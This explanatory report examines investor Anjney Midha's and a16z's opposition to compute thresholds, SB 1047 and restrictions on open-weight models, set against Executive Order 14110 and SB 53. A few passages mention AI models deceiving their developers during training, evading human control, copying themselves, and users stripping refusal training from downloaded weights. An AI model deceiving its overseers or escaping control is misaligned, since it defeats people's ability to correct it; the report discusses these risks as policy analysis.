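# Anjney Midha on Compute Thresholds and Frontier Model Licensing in Federal AI Policy

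## Midha, his former firm and the rules they opposed

Anjney Midha is a technology investor and the founder of AMP, a company that pools computing capacity for AI laboratories. He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, in 2023 and was a general partner there until he left to build AMP. In the American debate over AI law, he argues that government should pursue people who misuse AI models and place no liability on the people who build them. His former firm has made much the same argument in Washington.

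The rules they opposed apply to a developer because of the model it builds, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Some apply once training a model takes more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Others would restrict models that anyone can download, or would require developers to get government permission for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Two documents shaped the argument. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, 10^26 operations, and a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure. The order was later revoked, and the bill was vetoed.

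Midha's views need to be distinguished from a16z's. His fullest statement on thresholds is *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview about the California bill, while the firm submitted most of the federal filings. a16z also attaches a notice to its posts that the views in them are those of the individuals quoted and not of a16z.

### Career and interests

Before a16z, Midha cofounded and ran Ubiquity6, a computer-vision company. The chat service Discord bought it, and he became Discord's vice president for platform ecosystem, in charge of its products for developers, according to a16z's biography of him, *Anjney Midha*. Part of his work at a16z was helping the firm's startups get graphics processing units (GPUs), the scarce processors on which developers train AI, Roof reported in *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm*. She also reported that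 he told staff AMP would "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams." The a16z biography lists him as a venture partner, which suggests that he kept some tie to the firm after he stopped being a general partner.

AMP gathers computing capacity from several cloud companies and meters it out to research teams as they need it. It owns no data centers or GPUs, and its model is PJM Interconnect, which pools electricity across the northeastern United States. According to Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute*, Midha reasons that small labs must sign large, long contracts for computing even though their demand comes in bursts. AMP estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the computing inside independent labs sits idle, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. AMP also has a venture arm. The startups it backs get computing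 at cost, and AMP resells the surplus at what Midha calls a modest profit.

Midha has financial interests on both sides of the dispute over thresholds. He was a founding investor in Anthropic, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Midha also sits on the boards of younger companies, including the French lab Mistral, which has published models for anyone to download, and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs. A rule that burdened newcomers more than established labs could help his investment in Anthropic and hurt the others. AMP does better when labs train more. These holdings do not imply a single view of regulation. In Sifted's *A16z's Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs*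 (2025), Midha said that regulators were not necessarily the most urgent bottleneck for European startups.

### What the rules count and what they demand

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, through many small arithmetic steps. Training compute is the total number of those steps, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 100 trillion trillion operations.

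This total is different from a speed, which engineers write as FLOP/s, or operations per second, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled. Midha got the distinction right in his interview, but his interviewer gave the California threshold as 10^26 operations "per second" and then suggested that an Apple Macintosh G4 of the 1990s would have fallen under the bill. Midha called the comparison "a great historical example." A machine doing a billion operations a second, roughly that computer's speed, would need about three billion years to perform 10^26 of them.

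In a modern data center, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the capacity at which the federal order began to cover hardware, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum the whole time. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum and so take longer.

Nobody has settled which computation counts toward a threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on additional data. The European Union's AI Act counts all of these activities together. A developer close to a threshold could therefore exceed it under one method but not the other.

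Training a model produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. A company may keep its weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

A threshold determines only who has duties, and the duties can be light or heavy. A reporting requirement obliges a developer to tell the government about a model, but the developer can keep working without waiting for a reply. Registration puts the developer or the model on an official list. Under licensing, nobody may train or release a covered model until the government approves it, so a regulator that never replies stops the project.

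### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The term meant general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

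An official cannot easily tell in advance which models fit that description, so the order required Commerce to write and update technical conditions. Until Commerce wrote them, the order's own thresholds applied. The duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster in a single data center, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

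Model developers also had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how they guarded them. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and the steps they had taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

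These were only reporting requirements. Section 4.2 contained no approval step and did not let Commerce halt a training run or block a release because of what a report disclosed. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Elsewhere, it opened an inquiry into models with openly available weights.

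The legal authority for the developers' reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. It lets the president demand reports from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. Commerce wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models to the defense industry, whether those models would behave reliably inside military equipment, and how well their owners protected them from sabotage and theft. It justified the questions about biological weapons on the same grounds, arguing that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models.

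Commerce first gathered the information through a mandatory survey sent on January 26, 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule. A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. The bureau kept the order's 10^26 threshold but raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center, and left biological models to a separate survey. It also counted fine-tuning as training.

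The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies," and that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. It estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, although updates to the thresholds might limit the growth.

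The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the rule was based, one of 78 orders and memoranda he rescinded in *Executive Order 14148* (Trump, 2025). The preamble attacked diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI, so it does not show which part of Biden's order he objected to. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds tasks similar to those in Biden's order in the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of 2026, which expands voluntary oversight of frontier models but does not require licensing.

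### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it on May 21. Midha's interview appeared on June 19, while the bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly. He argued that a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would soon go out of date and catch startups, and he urged listeners to call their representatives. He did not mention Executive Order 14110, which was then in force and used the same number. His principle that regulators should "target misuses, not models" seems to count against a federal threshold too. It is unclear from the interview whether he would have fought as hard against a rule that required only reports.

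The bill's text changed after Midha spoke. According to a16z's June summary, developers would have had to certify before training that a model would not enable "hazardous capabilities." A new Frontier Model Division, funded by fees and fines, would have overseen developers, and those who misled it would have risked jail for perjury. An amendment had already added a cost test, so the bill covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. Legislators later replaced the division with a Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Midha had objected that developers would have to prove a negative. The amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), instead requires them to take reasonable care and no longer contains the perjury clause.

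In that version, a model would have been covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning fell below that level, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified copies. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, which partly answers the complaint about a fixed figure. The $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation.

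Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a written safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other harm of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought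 enough computing to train a covered model.

SB 1047 required far more than the federal order did. It forbade a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer judged that risk without needing an official's approval before release, so the bill was not a licensing law. The Attorney General could challenge the developer's judgment in court and seek damages, an injunction and civil penalties. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and for later ones 30 percent. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million.

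The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, for reasons that only partly overlapped with Midha's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the cost and scale of training were a poor guide to danger, and he faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. But he feared that the threshold would miss small, specialized models as dangerous as the large ones, whereas Midha feared that it would come to cover too many small developers. They disagreed more about the danger itself. Midha had spoken of "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety," while Newsom wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. A year later California enacted a successor, SB 53, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September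 2025* (2025) as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a name that reflects its emphasis on disclosure.

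## Should an amount of training compute trigger legal duties?

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that Midha had attacked a year earlier. His objection would apply to any compute threshold, because he argued that compute measures what goes into a model and that a law based on such a measure soon stops covering the models its drafters had in mind.

### Midha's argument and a16z's letter

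Midha compared training compute to the steel or electricity used to make a car. The amount of steel helps distinguish a truck from a sedan, but it doesn't directly show what either can do. He also argued that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date because, as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, developers will need far fewer than 10^26 operations to match a model that takes that many today. He concluded that "this threshold would quickly expand to cover many more models," and that startups and small developers would suffer.

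Midha thought that the bill's $100 million cost test had the same flaw and that nobody had agreed on which costs to count. He asked whether the total should include data purchases, researchers' pay, earlier training runs, and the human feedback used to align a model. He also asked whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model should add the cost of the original. He said small teams would struggle with such questions, while large companies could shape the answers.

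a16z (2024) developed the argument in a letter to Senator Wiener on August 2, which called the bill's thresholds "arbitrary and shifting." The firm claimed that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups routinely exceed $100 million. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors. Raising $100 million is different from spending it on the computing for one model, which is what the bill measured. a16z also complained that a state agency could rewrite the definition of a covered model from 2027 with no limits on its discretion. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A newly trained model had to exceed both thresholds, so the agency could not have reached cheap ones by lowering the operation count.

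The letter's figures on growth are also misleading. a16z counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year. In the bill, however, the 3 × 10^25 figure referred to computation spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models a16z named, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4, had used roughly that much for their entire training. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). a16z had a stronger objection that the draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and legislators later added one.

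### How a fixed count ages

Midha's argument combines two trends that affect a threshold differently. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, while better hardware lowers the price of each operation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which algorithmic progress had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

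Suppose the yearly gain is threefold and a model needs just over 10^26 operations today. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for such a run costs about $70 million, on what they call an optimistic assumption about prices. The table follows a model of the same performance over three years, holding the price of computing constant. It compares a rule that only counts operations with one that also covers any model of equivalent performance.

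| Years from now | Operations needed | Cost | Plain count of 10^26 | Equivalent-performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million | Covered | Covered |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $23 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7.8 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million | Not covered | Covered |

Under a plain count, efficiency gains alone take models out of the law's coverage. A developer that still uses 10^26 operations in the third year remains covered, and gets a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Midha's conclusion follows only under the equivalent-performance rule, which extends the law to projects that use less and less computation.

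The May 16, 2024 version of SB 1047 contained such a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote it as covering any model trained with enough computation that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Air Street Press' *California’s AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, from another investor in AI startups, pointed to the further problem that if one company trained a very large model badly, every model that matched its poor results could fall under the law.

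Legislators replaced that wording with the plain count and the cost test. Midha's interviewer had already described such an amendment, but Midha still answered with reasoning that suited the old draft.

His conclusion applies only partly to the federal order. The order's interim threshold counted only operations, so more efficient algorithms would have let capable models stay below it, but that was Newsom's worry rather than Midha's. More models would have crossed the threshold only if developers used more operations, and cheaper hardware makes that likely. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI processors doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of a 10^26 run from $70 million to about $2.6 million in a decade. A federal threshold left unchanged that long would have caught small companies. However, the Commerce Department could have changed it,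 and those companies would only have had to file reports.

The dollar test in SB 1047 changes in the opposite direction over time. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices kept falling at the same rate, it would buy four times as many after 4.2 years, so the amount of computation needed to trigger the law would rise without an amendment. Developers could still reach $100 million by spending more, but cheaper computing would not push them over it. Midha's claim that the dollar test shared the flaw of the fixed count is therefore wrong, although his complaint about which costs to include stands.

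The comparisons with old computers add nothing to the case against a training-compute threshold, because they confuse computing speed with total operations. Midha endorsed one such comparison, involving the Macintosh G4. In its letter, a16z made another, citing export controls from the 1990s that would now apply to smartphones. Those controls limited speed. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that a16z gives for an iPhone 14, the phone would take about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. The history is a better warning about the federal order's separate threshold for computing clusters, which did measure speed.

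Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, made a more careful version of the argument in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a conversation recorded after SB 53 became law. He called any number written into law "a time bomb," because a single chip will eventually be able to train a model above it. He said Nvidia's H100 chip performs four quadrillion operations per second, a thousand times what was possible ten years earlier. One H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold gain, a chip would need less than ten months. Appenzeller's prediction is plausible over a decade or more, which leaves legislators time to revise the number if they have made someone responsible for doing so.

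### How many models are above the line

Nobody can count these models exactly, since many developers no longer disclose enough about their training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 and only two with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch marked as speculative. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, but there may be larger runs whose size outsiders cannot estimate.

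The best available figure for now is a projection by Epoch, which expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (about 10 or 80 in alternative scenarios) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Similar growth has already happened at a lower threshold, from two models above 10^23 operations in 2017 to more than 200 by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared.

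These numbers support Midha's prediction that a fixed threshold would cover many more models. They give less support to his claim about who would bear the burden, because one company can train many models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems in 2025. Thirty models could all belong to such companies. A count of the developers with models above 10^26, along with their sizes, would test Midha's claim about the burden much better than a count of models.

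State law still uses the 10^26 figure. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It counts compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explained. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

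As of October 2025, New York's RAISE Act used the same compute benchmark, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The act applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, and it covered some smaller models derived from large ones. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of what Midha said about steel. Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, call compute a "very crude proxy for risk." They argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is a measure of its prediction errors, that a lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and that greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk. They add that how much risk those capabilities bring also depends on who wants to misuse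 the model and how well society can defend itself.

They support compute as a trigger anyway because a regulator can measure it early and easily. A developer can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of training data before training begins. Test results are available only during or after training, and the number of users only after release. A law that requires protection against theft during training needs a trigger that works by then. Cloud providers can also verify how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. With a given set of algorithms, a company cannot cut its training compute without making its model less capable.

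Compute also tracks cost, since a run ten times as large costs roughly ten times as much. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and most startups when it is first set. Midha's own analogy is consistent with using a threshold this way. If the quantity of steel can separate trucks from sedans, an inspector can use it to decide which vehicles to look at first, even though the inspector still has to examine a truck to establish whether it is dangerous.

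Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only for this first sorting. A developer whose model exceeded it would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the law required. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can try to show that the model does not pose a systemic risk. Most of the act's rules apply to uses such as hiring and education, regardless of compute.

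Any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool. When researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Tools like this can need so little computation that a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover much harmless research.

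Both works call for regular updates to the threshold, but it is uncertain whether it should rise or fall. A regulator would have to lower it as algorithms improve to keep covering models of a given capability, but raise it as computing gets cheaper to keep sparing small companies. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator should raise the threshold if models above it prove safe, and they suggest reviewing it at least every few months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes that Congress let the agency put a new figure into effect before taking public comments.

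A threshold could also rise automatically with the training compute of the largest model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute would catch about 15 new models a year, with little change over time, though the uncertainty is wide. This would keep coverage from growing steadily, but a model would drop out of the law once competitors had trained much larger ones, even if it was as dangerous as before.

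a16z would still object. In the firm's conversation about startups, Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, supposed for the sake of argument that lawmakers could keep a threshold up to date. He replied that startups should be able to compete at the frontier, so a rule that covered only the frontier would still burden some of them. This reveals more of the disagreement than the argument about obsolescence does. Updating can keep small companies away from the frontier out of the law, but a threshold is meant to cover a small company that trains one of the largest models in the world. Whether it should depends on how dangerous such a model might be and how heavy the duties are.

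### Compute spent after training

A more serious technical problem is that developers can improve a model without a larger initial training run. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it performs better with more time to reason. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

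Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can cut training compute by about a factor of 100 if they use 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of compute for inference. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26. They also estimate that reusing an existing model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. One way to do this is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. They recommend that regulators adjust their compute counts for both methods.

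Post-training, the second phase of training, raises a similar difficulty. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training accounted for 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. The higher estimates weaken the case for leaving post-training out. California includes it, which closes one gap but requires developers to track more work.

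Midha's questions about what to count therefore matter whether a threshold is set in operations or dollars. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) answer most of them in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the technical work behind a model, including data preparation, earlier runs and abandoned attempts, but not staff costs. They would leave out models and data that a developer obtained for free from others. They would also exempt training done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer could justify the exemption in an itemized report open to audit.

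The exemption for free models would help the startups that a16z worries about. Appenzeller pointed out that many of them build on an open-weight model and cannot know how much computation went into it. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, they would count only the computation they did themselves. To prevent abuse, a developer that had itself released the model recently, for example within the past six months, might still have to count the computation that went into it.

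Narrow accounting can make a model look far cheaper than it was. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That total did not include the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from.

Midha was right that no agreed standard existed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends excluding repeated computations and abandoned branches of development, which Casper and colleagues would include. But a legislature can settle which rule to adopt by writing one into law. SB 1047 had done this for much of Midha's list by counting only the price of the training compute, which excluded salaries and data purchases.

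A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Brookings reports that critics have raised this problem with both the compute and revenue thresholds in SB 53.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

If lawmakers must exempt startups, a16z would rather they base the exemption on revenue. Appenzeller and Perault argued that a company with large sales has a product in use and can afford lawyers, whereas a few researchers may raise $100 million and spend much of it on computing before they have a product or lawyers. They treated SB 53's $500 million figure as a reasonable threshold, but they still preferred to regulate harmful uses, with no exemption for small companies.

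Appenzeller himself gave the exception of a company that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after selling its product for about 15 months, when it had only tens of employees. Revenue, like compute, can therefore be a poor measure of a company's ability to comply. It is also a worse measure of danger than compute, because a revenue test would exempt a well-funded laboratory that trained an extremely capable model and used it internally without selling anything. SB 53 avoids this by using revenue only to add duties for developers already above the compute threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might one day also pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

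In a paper written before Dean Ball joined the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a developer's spending trigger legal duties. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. A covered company's duties would extend to all its relevant work, whatever the size of a particular model, so the law would apply to OpenAI's small reasoning models too.

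This approach also covers dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or fail to screen employees who could sabotage its security. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. A rule based on each model's training compute would miss all of these dangers.

A spending trigger would miss a dangerous model that a small developer built cheaply, and regulators would still have to decide which spending counts as AI research. But large companies already keep accounts of their spending, and the number of large companies changes more slowly than training methods do. A $1 billion threshold would also exempt nearly all the startups Midha wanted to protect.

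Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Midha that training compute is a poor trigger for legal duties, and expect it to become a worse one. They reject his alternative of regulating only misuse, because a model may learn to deceive its developers during training, before it has any users, and its later users will have little ability to detect this.

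## Should open-weight models face special restrictions?

Midha wants the government to promote open-weight models as well as leave them alone. In his interview about SB 1047, he named accelerating open source as one of three principles for AI policy and argued that modern AI would not exist without open source. His example was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google developed and published and OpenAI built on. He added that when Mistral or Facebook releases a model's weights, startups can build on the model without having to make the investment themselves.

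Midha's examples combine two practices, publishing research and releasing trained models. Google described the transformer in a 2017 research paper, so that example supports the first practice but doesn't show that labs need to do the second. His point about startups does concern weights, and it is stronger because adapting a released model costs far less than training one. The phrase "open source" also obscures a difference from ordinary software, since nobody can read a file of weights the way programmers read source code. Scientific American distinguishes the term from "open weight."

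Midha also objected that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies of their models. He compared this to making carmakers liable for accidents caused by drivers who had altered their cars. Such a rule would burden open-weight developers most, because once they publish the weights they can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a company that sells access to its model can. That lack of control is also the main argument for restricting open-weight models.

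Midha signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which acknowledges that malicious people can abuse openly available models. The signers argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

### a16z's first objections

In November 2023, days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a16z sent him a letter setting out its concerns. Press Herald named three of the signers: Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Its report did not mention Midha. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, told the newspaper that requiring companies to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He also thought the order could affect the open-source community.

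Casado made a fuller argument to a Senate forum that December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he argued that many people inspecting open code find its flaws faster than a single company can, that academics cannot afford to train their own large models, and that restrictions would help large companies and China. He also claimed that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions. That was wrong, and it weakens his point about inspection, because inspecting a model makes it safer only if the inspectors can understand what they find.

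Ben Horowitz, the firm's cofounder, went further, telling Axios (2024) that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture," meaning that established firms had shaped the rules to their advantage. But the order directed the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and placed no restrictions on them.

### The federal inquiry

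The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, ran the study. In February 2024 NTIA gave the public 30 days to comment. It asked how the risks of releasing weights compared with those of keeping them private, and how long open models usually took to match the performance of closed ones. It also asked whether the history of open-source software offered lessons, and whether open weights would help or hinder regulation. NTIA counted 332 comments, although Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362.

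a16z filed its comment under its legal name, AH Capital Management. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the firm told NTIA to be wary of generalized claims about the risks of open models and of calls to treat them differently from closed ones. It was especially suspicious of such claims from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition." The firm also argued that open models lower barriers to entry, protect against bias and benefit from the expertise of a wider community.

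A company's motive is a good reason to check its claims about risk, but it doesn't prove that the risk isn't real. a16z also had an interest, because it had backed Mistral. In the Open Source Initiative's list, Google, Microsoft, Meta and IBM all praised the benefits of open models, so the largest companies were not united against them. The data company Databricks came closest to Midha's position. It wanted to allow open weights even for frontier models and to place legal duties on whoever deploys a model in high-risk or consumer-facing uses.

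### The case for restriction

Withers (2024) detailed the risks of open-weight models in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. When people use a model over the internet, its owner can filter their requests, limit its answers, monitor for misuse and revoke access. Someone who downloads the weights can usually remove these safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training mostly leaves the underlying abilities in place, and a user with the weights can reverse it easily and cheaply. If someone later discovers a dangerous capability, the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

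A user can also make the model more capable than it was on release. Withers pointed out that good training data for cyberattacks, such as working exploits and records of how hackers developed them, was rarely public. A government with its own collection could fine-tune a downloaded model on it, and testing only the published version would miss this danger.

Withers also explained why open-source software is a poor guide to the security of open-weight models. A flaw in ordinary software endangers its users, so publishing the code protects them by letting more people find and fix it. Much of the danger from a powerful model comes from users who want to harm others, and publishing the weights gives them the model without its safeguards. The weights are also very hard to interpret, and even when researchers find a weakness, they may have no straightforward way to fix it. Casado's argument from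 public inspection does not address these points.

Two other groups also urged caution. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) was most concerned that humans might lose control of powerful autonomous systems. Withers suggested a more selective approach, in which the United States could encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of China's, so that other countries came to depend on them, while discouraging the release of its most advanced ones. This strategy assumed an American lead. It also addressed an inconsistency in American policy, which limited China's access to training chips through export controls but let Chinese labs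 download models they might have been unable to train.

### The marginal-risk test

Even if people can misuse an open-weight model, a government needs to know how much danger its release adds. A comment published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as search engines. The signers, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, wrote in a personal capacity.

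Their test has five parts. Suppose officials fear that criminals will use an open model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. An analyst would first specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how. Second, the analyst would establish what attackers can already do and how well existing defenses work. Third, the analyst would look for evidence that the open model makes the attack easier or more effective. Fourth, the analyst would ask whether defenders could adapt to the added risk, and fifth, state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

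The researchers applied the test to published studies of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, sexual images of people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. They found a complete analysis only for child sexual abuse material, and it showed a marginal risk that existing measures did not adequately address. The studies of the other six left out steps, such as examining what existing technology already made possible. In two preliminary assessments of their own, the researchers judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, partly because defenders can use AI too, and considerable for sexual images made without consent.

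For such images, they thought it might be best to intervene after release, for example by tracing how people use models. This supports Midha's preference for pursuing misuse. They also shared his concern about liability, warning that it could discourage open developers by making them responsible for uses they cannot easily control. They did not rule out duties on developers, but they wanted substantial evidence before the government imposed any, and suggested that disclosure requirements could help produce it.

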